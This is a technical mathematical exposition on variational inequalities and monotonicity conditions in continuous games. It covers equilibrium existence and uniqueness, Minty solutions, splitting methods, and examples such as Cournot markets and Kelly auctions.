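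Without any such property, the converse fails. Suppose two players choose numbers in $[-1,1]$, where player 1 wants to be far from player 2 and player 2 wants to be close to player 1. Their costs are $-(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, and the first is not convex in $x_1$. The gradient field is $2(x_2 - x_1)$ in both coordinates, so every profile with $x_1 = x_2$ solves the variational inequality. None of these profiles is an equilibrium, because player 1 can always lower its cost by moving away, and no other profile is an equilibrium either.

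The proof never compares $F$ at two different profiles, so it makes no difference whether the Jacobian is symmetric. In the three-firm game with its original capacities, $(1,1,1)$ solves the variational inequality for every $c$, although the game has no potential. If there is a potential $\Phi$, then $F = \nabla\Phi$ and the condition becomes

$$\nabla\Phi(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x\in X,$$

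which is the first-order condition for a minimum of $\Phi$ over $X$. Unless $\Phi$ is convex, saddle points can satisfy it too.

### Existence from a fixed point

The variational inequality also gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. A point $p$ is the projection of $z$ onto $X$ exactly when $(z - p)\cdot(x - p) \le 0$ for every $x$ in $X$. Setting $z = x^* - \eta F(x^*)$ and $p = x^*$ turns this into the variational inequality, so for any step size $\eta > 0$,

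$$x^* \text{ is a solution} \iff x^* = \Pi_X\big(x^* - \eta F(x^*)\big).$$

*On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Arefizadeh and Nedić, 2025) uses this characterisation with $\eta = 1$. The right-hand side is the online gradient descent update, so the fixed points of simultaneous gradient play are exactly the equilibria.

Projection never increases the distance between two points, so it is continuous. If $F$ is also continuous, the projected gradient update is a continuous map from $X$ to itself. Since $X$ is compact and convex, this map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and that point solves the variational inequality. If the costs are convex, it is also a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not require $F$ to be monotone.

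If $F$ is not continuous, the variational inequality may have no solution. On $[-1,1]$, let $F(x) = -1$ for $x \le 0$ and $F(x) = 1$ for $x > 0$. This $F$ is never zero, and $-F$ points into the interval at both endpoints, so no point solves the inequality. Yet $F$ is the slope of the convex cost $|x|$, with the left-hand slope used at the kink, and that cost has a minimum at 0. Existence can also fail if the action sets are not compact. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour point out that convex costs and a monotone $F$ do not guarantee an equilibrium on unbounded action sets, though strong monotonicity does.

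### The Stampacchia and Minty forms

The inequality so far is the Stampacchia, or standard, form, in which $F$ is evaluated at the candidate $x^*$. The Minty form evaluates it at every other profile instead:

$$F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x \in X.$$

Wherever the players are, their joint gradient step thus never points away from a Minty solution. Convergence proofs need such a property because they must control play before it reaches an equilibrium. Some authors call the two kinds of solution "strong" and "weak". *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) avoids those names because "weak Minty solution" already refers to a relaxation of the Minty form.

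Minty's lemma relates the two forms. Arefizadeh and Nedić state it in two parts, which separates the roles of continuity and monotonicity.

**If $F$ is continuous, every Minty solution is a standard solution.** Take a Minty solution $x^*$ and any feasible $x$, and apply the Minty inequality at the intermediate point $x^* + s(x - x^*)$, which is feasible because $X$ is convex. Dividing by $s > 0$ gives

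$$F\big(x^* + s(x - x^*)\big)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0.$$

Because $F$ is continuous, the left-hand side tends to $F(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*)$ as $s$ tends to zero. Without continuity, the argument can fail. For the discontinuous $F$ above, 0 is a Minty solution, since $F(x)\,x = |x|$, but the standard form has no solution.

**If $F$ is monotone, every standard solution is a Minty solution.** Monotonicity means that $(F(x) - F(y))\cdot(x - y) \ge 0$ for every pair of profiles. Taking $y = x^*$ gives

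$$F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge F(x^*)\cdot(x - x^*) \ge 0.$$

This uses monotonicity only for pairs that include $x^*$, so weaker assumptions can be enough. For instance, *On Star Monotone Operators* (2026) proves that the standard form is equivalent to a strengthened Minty form under conditions on how $F$ behaves along rays from the solution.

The converse fails for $F(x) = -x$ on $[-1,1]$. The point 0 solves the standard form because $F(0) = 0$. A Minty solution $x^*$ would have to satisfy $-x(x - x^*) \ge 0$ for every $x$. At $x = 1$ this requires $x^* \ge 1$, and at $x = -1$ it requires $x^* \le -1$, so no Minty solution exists. A gradient step from any nonzero point leads away from 0.

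This $F$ comes from a single player with the non-convex cost $-x^2/2$, but the same failure occurs in games with convex costs. If both players have cost $-x_1x_2$, each cost is linear in the player's own action, and the equilibria are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The Minty inequality requires $x^* = (1,1)$ at $x = (1,1)$ and $x^* = (-1,-1)$ at $x = (-1,-1)$, so no $x^*$ satisfies it at both points. Convexity in each player's own action therefore guarantees an equilibrium but not a Minty solution.

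The lemma also implies that the set of Nash equilibria is convex in a monotone game with continuous $F$. For a fixed $x$, the points $x^*$ that satisfy the Minty inequality form a half-space, so the set of all Minty solutions is the intersection of $X with these half-spaces and is convex. The Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly the Minty solutions, so if two points are equilibria, every point on the line segment between them is also an equilibrium.

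### How far a profile is from equilibrium

Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, compare three measures of how close a profile $x$ is to equilibrium. The most direct is the summed gains from deviation, the total that the players could save if each moved alone:

$$\mathrm{TG}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N \Big(f_i(x) - \min_{y_i \in X_i} f_i(y_i, x_{-i})\Big).$$

The gap replaces each cost by its tangent at $x$:

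$$\mathrm{Gap}(x) = \max_{y \in X} F(x)\cdot(x - y).$$

The tangent residual measures the part of $F(x)$ that the boundary does not block. Let $N_X(x)$ be the normal cone at $x$, the set of vectors $c$ with $c\cdot(y - x) \le 0$ for every feasible $y$. It contains only the zero vector when $x$ is in the interior of $X$. The tangent residual is

$$r(x) = \min_{c \in N_X(x)} \|F(x) + c\|.$$

With convex costs, each measure is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If no two feasible profiles are more than $D$ apart, then

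$$\mathrm{TG}(x) \le \mathrm{Gap}(x) \le D\, r(x).$$

The left inequality holds because tangents lie below convex costs and so overstate the possible savings. For the right one, take any $c$ in the normal cone. Since $c\cdot(x - y) \ge 0$,

$$F(x)\cdot(x - y) \le (F(x) + c)\cdot(x - y) \le \|F(x) + c\|\,D,$$

and choosing the best $c$ gives the bound. Cai and Zheng state the result for monotone games, but neither step uses monotonicity.

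In the three-firm game with a capacity of 2, suppose nobody produces anything. Each firm could save 1 by producing one unit, so the summed gains are 3. The gradient field is $(-2,-2,-2)$, so the tangent to each firm's cost gives a saving of 4 at full capacity, and the gap is 12. The tangent residual and the diameter are both $2\sqrt3$, so their product is also 12. The gap equals the summed gains when each player's cost is linear in their own action, as in the mixed version of a finite game.

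The norm of $F$ alone is not a suitable measure under constraints. With a capacity of ½, for example, it equals $\sqrt3$ at the equilibrium $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the tangent residual is zero because the normal cone contains $(1,1,1)$. If every firm instead produces 0.49, the profile is in the interior and the residual is about 1.77, although the gap is only about 0.03. A small tangent residual guarantees a small gap, but the residual can be large even when play is very close to an equilibrium.

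Researchers use the tangent residual because it is useful in proofs. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, studied the extragradient method, which takes a trial step before each actual one. In their numerical examples, the gap and the natural residual, $\|x - \Pi_X(x - F(x))\|$, sometimes rise from one step to the next. The natural residual is the distance a gradient step of size 1 would move play. They proved that the tangent residual never rises under this method when $F$ is monotone and the steps are small enough. The tangent residual also bounds the other two measures, so a convergence rate for it gives a rate for them as well.

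None of these measures is a distance in the space of actions. For instance, in the zero-sum game with costs $\pm\varepsilon x_1x_2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$ even at the corners, the points farthest from the equilibrium.

### Constraints that the players share

So far each player's action set has been fixed, but when firms share a transmission line or a limit on total pollution, each firm's feasible actions depend on what the others do. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can do better by switching alone to another feasible action. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the idea to Debreu's 1952 work and his 1954 paper with Arrow on economic equilibrium. They also report an objection by Tatsuro Ichiishi, who called such a model a "pseudo-game" because players who move simultaneously cannot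 know which of their actions are feasible. They reply in part that nobody has to play the game. In one of their examples, a single operator computes the equilibrium to set the transmission power on a bundle of internet lines.

If each player's feasible set depends on the others' actions in a different way, the result is a quasi-variational inequality. As described in *Convergence Analysis of Non-Strongly-Monotone Stochastic Quasi-Variational Inequalities* (2024), the standard inequality must hold over a set $K(x^*)$ that depends on the solution. The problem is easier when all players share the constraint $x \in C$, where $C$ is convex. Every solution of the ordinary variational inequality over $C$ is then a generalised equilibrium, because the proof of the converse above changes only one player's action at a time.

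The other half of the proof fails because it adds up separate moves by the players, and a joint move within $C$ may consist of individual moves that would each violate the constraint. Facchinei and Kanzow give an example with costs $(x_1 - 1)^2$ and $(x_2 - \tfrac12)^2$ and the shared constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Every profile $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ with $\alpha$ between $\tfrac12$ and $1$ is a generalised equilibrium, but only $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ solves the variational inequality.

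An equilibrium of this special kind is called a variational equilibrium. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, describe it as economically appealing because all players face the same shadow price for the shared resource. In the example, relaxing the constraint slightly would save each player ½ per unit at $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$, whereas at $(1,0)$ it would save nothing for player 1 and 1 per unit for player 2.

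However, that selection depends on the units of cost. Doubling player 1's cost changes neither player's preferences nor the set of generalised equilibria, but it moves the variational equilibrium to $(\tfrac56,\tfrac16)$. This cannot happen when the players have separate action sets, because the inequality then splits into one condition per player, and rescaling a player's cost does not change that player's condition. The example supports the caution in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) that variational equilibria are easier to compute but not always preferable to other generalised equilibria.

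Shared constraints also complicate gradient play, since a player cannot project onto $C$ without knowing the others' actions. Tatarenko and colleagues replace this projection with a smooth penalty for violating the constraints, so each player projects only onto their own action set. They prove that the squared distance to the variational equilibrium falls at a rate of $1/t^{2/3}$ in strongly monotone games where some action profile satisfies every shared constraint with strict inequality.

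### Splitting methods

Briceño-Arias and Combettes treat ordinary and shared constraints together. Let $\varphi$ be the convex function common to all players' costs in their model, and let $B$ stack the gradients of the players' individual terms. The inequality they impose is that $B$ is monotone. They look for a profile that satisfies the monotone inclusion

$$0 \in \partial\varphi(x) + B(x),$$

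where the subdifferential $\partial\varphi(x)$ is the set of slopes of all planes that touch $\varphi$ at $x$ and lie nowhere above it. Every solution is a Nash equilibrium. If $\varphi$ is zero on a convex set $C$ and infinite outside it, then $\partial\varphi$ is the normal cone of $C$, and the inclusion is the variational inequality for $B$ over $C$.

A splitting method handles $\varphi$ and $B$ in separate steps. It takes an ordinary gradient step for $B$, known as a forward step. For $\varphi$ it takes a backward step, which moves from a point $z$ to the minimiser of $\varphi(p) + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\|p - z\|^2$ over $p$, written $\mathrm{prox}_{\gamma\varphi}(z)$. When $\varphi$ only encodes a constraint set, the backward step is projection onto that set. The forward-backward method,

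$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{prox}_{\gamma\varphi}\big(x_t - \gamma B(x_t)\big),$$

is then online gradient descent by all players at once. Briceño-Arias and Combettes prove convergence for step sizes below $2/\chi$ if $B$ is cocoercive, meaning that

$$(B(x) - B(y))\cdot(x - y) \ge \tfrac1\chi\|B(x) - B(y)\|^2.$$

The zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ violates this, because the left-hand side is always zero. For such games they offer a forward-backward-forward method, which evaluates $B$ a second time at the trial point $p_t$:

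$$p_t = \mathrm{prox}_{\gamma\varphi}\big(x_t - \gamma B(x_t)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\big(B(x_t) - B(p_t)\big).$$

The extragradient method converges whenever a solution exists, $B$ is monotone and Lipschitz with constant $\chi$, and the step sizes stay below $1/\chi$. In the zero-sum game, away from the boundary, one step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \gamma^2 + \gamma^4$, whereas plain gradient play multiplies it by $1 + \gamma^2$. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the factors are about 0.81 and 1.25.

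The three-firm game satisfies both sets of conditions, but with different constants. Forward-backward allows steps up to $4/(4 + 3c^2)$, and forward-backward-forward allows steps up to $1/\sqrt{4 + 3c^2}$. For $c = 1$ these limits are about 0.57 and 0.38, so forward-backward, the simpler method, can take longer steps. For $c = 10$ they are about 0.013 and 0.057, so forward-backward-forward can take steps more than four times as long because of its second gradient evaluation.

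## Monotonicity and the conditions close to it

In a monotone game every equilibrium is also a Minty solution, so the players' joint gradient step never points away from it. Monotonicity belongs to a family of conditions of different strengths. Each compares the gradient field $F$ at two feasible profiles $x$ and $y$:

- $F$ is monotone if $(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y) \ge 0$ for all $x$ and $y$.
- $F$ is strictly monotone if this product is positive whenever $x \ne y$.
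- $F$ is strongly monotone if, for some $\mu > 0$, the product is at least $\mu\|x-y\|^2$.
- $F$ is cocoercive if, for some $\lambda > 0$, the product is at least $\lambda\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2$.

The product is the sum, over all players, of the change in a player's marginal cost times the change in that player's action. In a monotone game, one player's term can be negative as long as the sum is at least zero.

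Authors define "monotone" differently. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, use the weak inequality. Mertikopoulos and Zhou, as well as Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, require the strict one, which Rosen called diagonal strict concavity. A convergence theorem for "monotone games" in the strict sense does not cover the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, because the inner product in the inequality is always zero there.

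### What the conditions mean for motion

Suppose two copies of the same game start from different profiles and follow $\dot x = -F(x)$ and $\dot y = -F(y)$. Away from the boundary, the distance between them obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2 = -(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y).$$

If two copies of the continuous-time gradient dynamics start from different points, the distance between them never increases in a monotone game, and it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$ in a $\mu$-strongly monotone game. Some authors therefore call such games contractive or dissipative.

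Cocoercivity gives a similar guarantee for steps of finite size. Write $\Delta F = F(x) - F(y)$. After one gradient step of size $\eta$ from each profile, the squared distance is

$$\|x-y\|^2 - 2\eta\,\Delta F\cdot(x-y) + \eta^2\|\Delta F\|^2 \;\le\; \|x-y\|^2 - \eta(2\lambda-\eta)\|\Delta F\|^2,$$

so steps no longer than $2\lambda$ never drive two profiles apart. Monotonicity alone does not ensure this, as the outward steps in the zero-sum game show.

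### The Jacobian test

For a continuously differentiable $F$, integrating along the segment from $y$ to $x$ gives, with $v = x - y$,

$$(F(x)-F(y))\cdot v = \int_0^1 v\cdot J(y+sv)\,v\;ds.$$

Since $v\cdot Jv = v\cdot J_s v$, where $J_s$ is the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $F$ is monotone if $J_s(x)$ is positive semidefinite at every profile, and strongly monotone if $J_s(x) - \mu I$ is positive semidefinite at every profile. When the feasible set has an interior, the converses also hold, because one can take $y$ very close to $x$ in any direction. For mixed strategies, whose probabilities must sum to one, these inequalities need to hold only for vectors $v$ whose entries sum to zero for each player.

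If $J_s$ is positive definite everywhere, then $F$ is strictly monotone, but the converse is false. A single player with cost $x^4/4$ on $[-1,1]$ has $F = x^3$, which is strictly monotone even though its derivative is zero at $x = 0$. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) defines strict monotonicity as positive definiteness of $J_s$, which is a stronger requirement than Rosen's.

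The antisymmetric part of $J$ does not affect the test, so a game can be arbitrarily far from having a potential and still be strongly monotone. In the ring of three firms, $J_s = 2I$ for every $c$, so $\mu = 2$ regardless of the strength of the rotation. The rotation does affect the cocoercivity constant, which is $\lambda = 2/(4+3c^2)$ in this game.

If a potential $\Phi$ exists, $J$ is its matrix of second derivatives, and the game is monotone exactly when $\Phi$ is convex. When both players have cost $-x_1x_2$, each player's cost is convex in their own action, but the potential is not convex, so the game is not monotone. Monotonicity does imply that each player's cost is convex in their own action, because when $x$ and $y$ differ only in player $i$'s action, the definition requires only that $i$'s marginal cost not fall as that action rises.

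### Rosen's uniqueness theorem

Suppose $F$ is strictly monotone and $x^*$ and $y^*$ are both Nash equilibria. Each solves the variational inequality, so

$$F(x^*)\cdot(y^*-x^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(y^*)\cdot(x^*-y^*)\ge 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(F(x^*)-F(y^*))\cdot(x^*-y^*)\le 0$. Under strict monotonicity, this holds only if $x^* = y^*$. Compact action sets and convex costs guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so there is exactly one.

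Rosen proved more than this, because the players' conditions hold separately. For each player $i$,

$$\big(F_i(x^*)-F_i(y^*)\big)\cdot(x_i^*-y_i^*) \le 0,$$

and one may multiply these inequalities by any positive numbers $r_i$ before adding them. The equilibrium is therefore unique if, for some choice of weights,

$$\sum_i r_i\,\big(F_i(x)-F_i(y)\big)\cdot(x_i-y_i) > 0 \quad\text{whenever } x\ne y.$$

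Equal weights often suffice. For instance, *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) verifies the inequality with every $r_i = 1$ and uses Rosen's results for the existence and uniqueness of the equilibrium.

Uniqueness can also be proved without summing over players. It is enough that, for any two different profiles, at least one player's own term is positive, because no player's term can be positive when both profiles are equilibria. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) uses a uniform version of this property for ten players with Jacobian $I + KG$. Here $G$ is a symmetric network matrix with smallest eigenvalue $-1$, and $K$ is diagonal, with nine entries of 0.1 and one of 0.9. The game is not strongly monotone because one player responds to the others nine times as strongly as the rest do. In this example, uniqueness also follows from Rosen's weights. With $r_i =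 1/K_i$, the Jacobian becomes $K^{-1}+G$, which is symmetric with eigenvalues of at least $1/0.9 - 1 \approx 0.11$.

### Weights at work in a Cournot market

In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price. Mertikopoulos and Zhou consider a version in which firms affect the price unequally. Firm $i$ produces $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, and the price is $a - \sum_j b_jx_j$ with every $b_j > 0$. In cost form,

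$$f_i(x) = c_ix_i - x_i\Big(a - \sum_j b_jx_j\Big), \qquad F_i(x) = c_i - a + \sum_j b_jx_j + b_ix_i.$$

The price here is linear at all outputs; a floor at zero would destroy even the convexity of the costs. With two firms,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2b_1 & b_2\\ b_1 & 2b_2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_s = \begin{pmatrix} 2b_1 & \tfrac12(b_1+b_2)\\ \tfrac12(b_1+b_2) & 2b_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part is positive definite exactly when its determinant is positive, or equivalently when $(b_1+b_2)^2 < 16\,b_1b_2$. With $\rho = b_1/b_2$, this becomes $\rho^2 - 14\rho + 1 < 0$, so the game is not monotone when one firm's price impact is more than $7+4\sqrt3 \approx 13.9$ times the other's.

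Now multiply firm $i$'s row by $r_i = b_i$. The entries become $b_ib_j$ off the diagonal and $2b_i^2$ on it. This matrix is symmetric, and for any number of firms

$$\sum_{i,j} v_i\,(r_iJ_{ij})\,v_j = \sum_i b_i^2v_i^2 + \Big(\sum_i b_iv_i\Big)^2,$$

which is positive unless $v = 0$. The game therefore has a convex weighted potential and a unique equilibrium for all values of the $b_i$. The unweighted test fails only because it adds up the firms' costs at face value, and restating one firm's accounts in another currency would change the result without changing anybody's incentives.

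### Where the weights go

Rosen's condition would be of little use for learning if the players had to know the weights. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) recounts that Rosen's own convergence theorem for play out of equilibrium concerns a weighted gradient system, in which the weights set the players' speeds, so that player $i$ moves at $r_i$ times the gradient.

Bravo and colleagues put them in the distance function of the proof instead. In mirror descent with a function $h$ whose curvature is at least $K$, each player's step satisfies

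$$D_h(x_i^*, x_{i,t+1}) \le D_h(x_i^*, x_{i,t}) - \eta_t\, F_i(x_t)\cdot(x_{i,t}-x_i^*) + \frac{\eta_t^2}{2K}\|F_i(x_t)\|^2.$$

Weighting each player's distance by $r_i$ and summing over players gives $\sum_i r_i D_h(x_i^*, x_{i,t})$, which falls by $\eta_t\sum_i r_iF_i(x_t)\cdot(x_{i,t}-x_i^*)$, apart from a term of order $\eta_t^2$. Rosen's inequality makes the latter sum positive away from equilibrium. The update rule doesn't contain the weights, so the players don't need to know them or even that they exist. The same argument covers players whose step sizes differ by constant factors, since dividing $r_i$ by player $i$'s factor restores the common step size.

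In the Cournot market, the ordinary distance to equilibrium can rise while the weighted distance falls. Let $a = 120$, $b_1 = 20$ and $b_2 = 1$, with no production costs. The equilibrium is $(2, 40)$. Suppose firm 1 produces 1 and firm 2 produces 44. The gradient field is $(-36, -12)$, so both firms expand. This moves firm 1 towards its equilibrium output but firm 2 further from its own, because firm 1's shortfall keeps the price high. In continuous play, half the ordinary squared distance to equilibrium rises at a rate of 12, while half the weighted squared distance, $\tfrac12\big(20(x_1-2)^2 + (x_2-40)^2\big)$, falls at a rate of 672. An observer who tracked only the ordinary distance might conclude that play was diverging.

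### Conditions that refer to one equilibrium

Convergence proofs of this kind never compare two arbitrary profiles. They compare the current profile with an equilibrium, which suggests assuming only that much. Mertikopoulos and Zhou call an equilibrium $x^*$ variationally stable if

$$F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) > 0$$

at every other feasible $x$ near $x^*$, and globally variationally stable if the inequality holds at every other feasible $x$. They took the name from evolutionary stability, a similar condition in biology for a population's mix of behaviours. Strict monotonicity implies the global version, since then $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) > F(x^*)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge 0$.

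A globally stable equilibrium is the game's only equilibrium. If $y$ were another, the variational inequality at $y$ would give $F(y)\cdot(x^*-y)\ge 0$, which contradicts stability. If $J_s$ is positive definite at an equilibrium, that equilibrium is locally variationally stable and no other equilibrium lies close by.

Their example of a stable equilibrium without monotonicity has one player, who chooses $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. In cost form,

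$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^d \sqrt{1+x_\ell} - 1, \qquad F_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+x_\ell}}.$$

The minimum is at the origin, and $F(x)\cdot x = \tfrac12\sum_\ell x_\ell/\sqrt{1+x_\ell}$ is positive everywhere else, so the origin is globally stable. But each $F_\ell$ falls as $x_\ell$ rises, so $(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y)$ is negative, and monotonicity fails, for every pair of different points $x$ and $y$.

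That cost is not convex, but a game with convex costs can also be stable without being monotone. Let two players choose numbers in $[-1,1]$ with costs $f_i = \tfrac12x_i^2 + x_1^2x_2^2$, each convex in the player's own action. Then $F(x)\cdot x = x_1^2+x_2^2+4x_1^2x_2^2$, so $(0,0)$ is globally stable. But at $(1,1)$ the Jacobian has 3 on the diagonal and 4 off it, which gives an eigenvalue of $-1$, so the game is not monotone. It also satisfies the quantitative condition $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge\mu\|x-x^*\|^2$ with $\mu = 1$, which *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* calls quasi-strong monotonicity.

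When a potential is convex but not strictly convex, equilibria can form a continuum, and then no single equilibrium can be globally stable. Mertikopoulos and Zhou therefore extend the definition to sets, requiring that for each $x^*$ in the set, the product be positive at every $x$ outside the set and zero at every $x$ inside it. Under a convex potential, the whole set of equilibria is globally stable in this sense. The zero-sum game with costs $\pm x_1x_2$ fails even the set version, because $F(x)\cdot x = 0$ at every profile while $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium.

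Pseudo-monotonicity weakens the definition of monotonicity in another way. It still refers to all pairs of profiles, but it requires only that

$$F(y)\cdot(x-y)\ge 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad F(x)\cdot(x-y)\ge 0.$$

If $y$ is an equilibrium, the left-hand inequality in the definition of pseudo-monotonicity holds for every $x$, so every equilibrium of a pseudo-monotone game is a Minty solution. Many proofs that assume monotonicity need only this property. The slope of the one-dimensional cost $\sqrt{1+x}$ on $[0,1]$ is pseudo-monotone because it is always positive, but it is not monotone because it decreases as $x$ grows.

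Quasi-monotonicity relaxes the premise further to $F(y)\cdot(x-y) > 0$, and a solution of the variational inequality then need not be a Minty solution. For example, the cost $x^3/3$ on $[-1,1]$ gives $F = x^2$, and 0 solves the variational inequality but is not a Minty solution. *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) lists these relaxations but assumes only the Minty condition, that at least one Minty solution exists.

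### How the conditions are related

In the table below, the action sets are compact and convex, and the costs are smooth. $F$ is Lipschitz if its change between any two profiles is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. The two-player counterexamples use actions in $[-1,1]$, except for the Cournot market.

| Condition | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Convex potential with Lipschitz gradient | Cocoercive | Strictly monotone: potential $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ |
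| Strongly monotone and Lipschitz | Strictly monotone; cocoercive | A potential exists: the ring of three firms |
| Strictly monotone | Monotone; globally stable equilibrium | Strongly monotone or cocoercive: costs $\tfrac14x_1^4+x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac14x_2^4-x_1x_2$ |
| Cocoercive | Monotone | Strictly monotone: potential $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ |
| Monotone | Pseudo-monotone; costs convex in own action | Cocoercive, or a stable equilibrium: costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ |
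| Pseudo-monotone | Every equilibrium is a Minty solution | Monotone: cost $\sqrt{1+x}$ on $[0,1]$ |
| Globally stable equilibrium | Minty solution exists; equilibrium unique | Pseudo-monotone: costs $\tfrac12x_i^2+x_1^2x_2^2$ |
| Strictly monotone after weighting | Unique equilibrium | Monotone without weights: Cournot with $b_1/b_2 > 13.9$ |
| Costs convex in own action | An equilibrium exists | Minty solution exists: both costs $-x_1x_2$ |

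A strongly monotone field with Lipschitz constant $L$ is cocoercive with $\lambda = \mu/L^2$, because $\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2 \le L^2\|x-y\|^2$. For a convex potential whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* uses a standard result in convex optimisation to get $\lambda = 1/L$. It also gives the example of the potential $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$, for which every profile with $x_1+x_2=0$ is an equilibrium. In a cocoercive game, $F$ must take the same value at all equilibria, because $\langle F(x)-F(y), x-y\rangle \le 0$ for any two equilibria $x$ and $y$.

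### Games that qualify

A two-player zero-sum game is monotone, however strongly the players affect each other, if player 1's cost $f$ is convex in $x_1$ and concave in $x_2$. Player 2's cost is $-f$, so the diagonal blocks of $J$ are positive semidefinite and the off-diagonal blocks cancel in the symmetric part. Rock-paper-scissors in mixed strategies is one example. Dong and colleagues also name chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. That must be a mistake, because chicken is not zero-sum, and its two pure equilibria have non-equilibria between them, whereas the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set.

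Zero-sum polymatrix games extend two-player zero-sum games to many players. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) notes that the monotonicity product in these games is exactly zero for every pair of profiles. They therefore satisfy the weak inequality with equality, so they meet none of the strict conditions.

The Kelly auction is strictly monotone once weighted, although it has no potential. Take one unit of a resource, bidders who value it at $g_i$, an entry barrier $d > 0$ and $S = d + \sum_j x_j$. Dividing bidder $i$'s cost by $g_i$ leaves a Jacobian $M$ with entries $\big(1 - 2x_i/S\big)/S^2$, plus a further $1/S^2$ on the diagonal. With $\sigma = \sum_i v_i$, completing the square gives

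$$v\cdot Mv = \frac{1}{S^2}\left[\Big\|v - \frac{\sigma}{S}x\Big\|^2 + \sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{\|x\|^2}{S^2}\Big)\right].$$

This is positive for every $v\ne0$, because $\|x\| < S$ makes the second term positive unless $\sigma = 0$, in which case the first term is $\|v\|^2$. Equal weights therefore suffice in the small auction with two bidders who both value the unit at 4.5. Bravo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for several resources using Goodman's 1980 criterion, which requires each cost to be strictly convex in the player's own action and concave in the others' actions, and a weighted sum of the costs to be convex. The criterion is close to what other authors call social convexity. *Online Monotone Games* (2017) gives examples showing that neither social convexity nor unweighted monotonicity implies the other.

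*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound on the auction's strong monotonicity constant. With weights $1/g_i$, one unit for sale, total budgets $B$ and entry barrier $d$, the bound is $d/(d+B)^3$. For the small auction, where each bidder can bid up to 3, this is $1/343$. The bound shrinks quickly as budgets grow relative to the entry barrier.

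Lin and colleagues also treat a game between retailers, in which retailer $i$ sets a price $p_i$ and faces demand $\sum_j a_{ij}p_j$ plus a constant. The game is strongly monotone if $A + A^\top$ is negative definite, where $A$ is the matrix of the $a_{ij}$. This holds if the effect of each product's price on its own demand outweighs both the effects of other prices on that demand and the effects of its price on demand for the other products. Lin and colleagues consider this realistic unless the products are barely differentiated.

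Pro-rata games can fail Rosen's condition, as *Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) points out. In these games, players pay into a pool and divide a concave return on the total $Q$ in proportion to their payments; the Kelly auction has this form. One return the paper considers for $n$ players is $\min(Q, 3n)$. While the total stays below $3n$, each player gets back exactly what they paid in, so $F$ is constant and no weights can make the product positive.

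### Can anyone check the condition?

The main objection to monotonicity is that it is a strong requirement on the whole game, and players cannot verify it from what they observe, even if they know their own cost functions completely. Suppose player 1's cost is $\tfrac12x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$, so that their gradient is $x_1 + 3x_2$ whatever player 2's cost is. If player 2's cost is $\tfrac12x_2^2 - 3x_1x_2$, then $J_s = I$ and the game is strongly monotone. If it is $\tfrac12x_2^2 + 3x_1x_2$ instead, the eigenvalues of $J_s$ are $4$ and $-2$, so the game is not monotone.

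With data pooled from all players, a single pair of profiles with a negative product refutes monotonicity, but no finite number of pairs establishes it without further knowledge of how $F$ varies between them. One negative pair does not rule out the weighted condition, because the game might still satisfy it under a different choice of Rosen's weights.

Checking monotonicity can be computationally hard even when all the cost functions are known. If the costs are quadratic, $J$ is constant and one eigenvalue calculation determines whether the game is monotone. For general polynomial costs, Leon and colleagues prove that deciding monotonicity is strongly NP-hard, even when one player's cost has degree three in that player's own action. So no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP.

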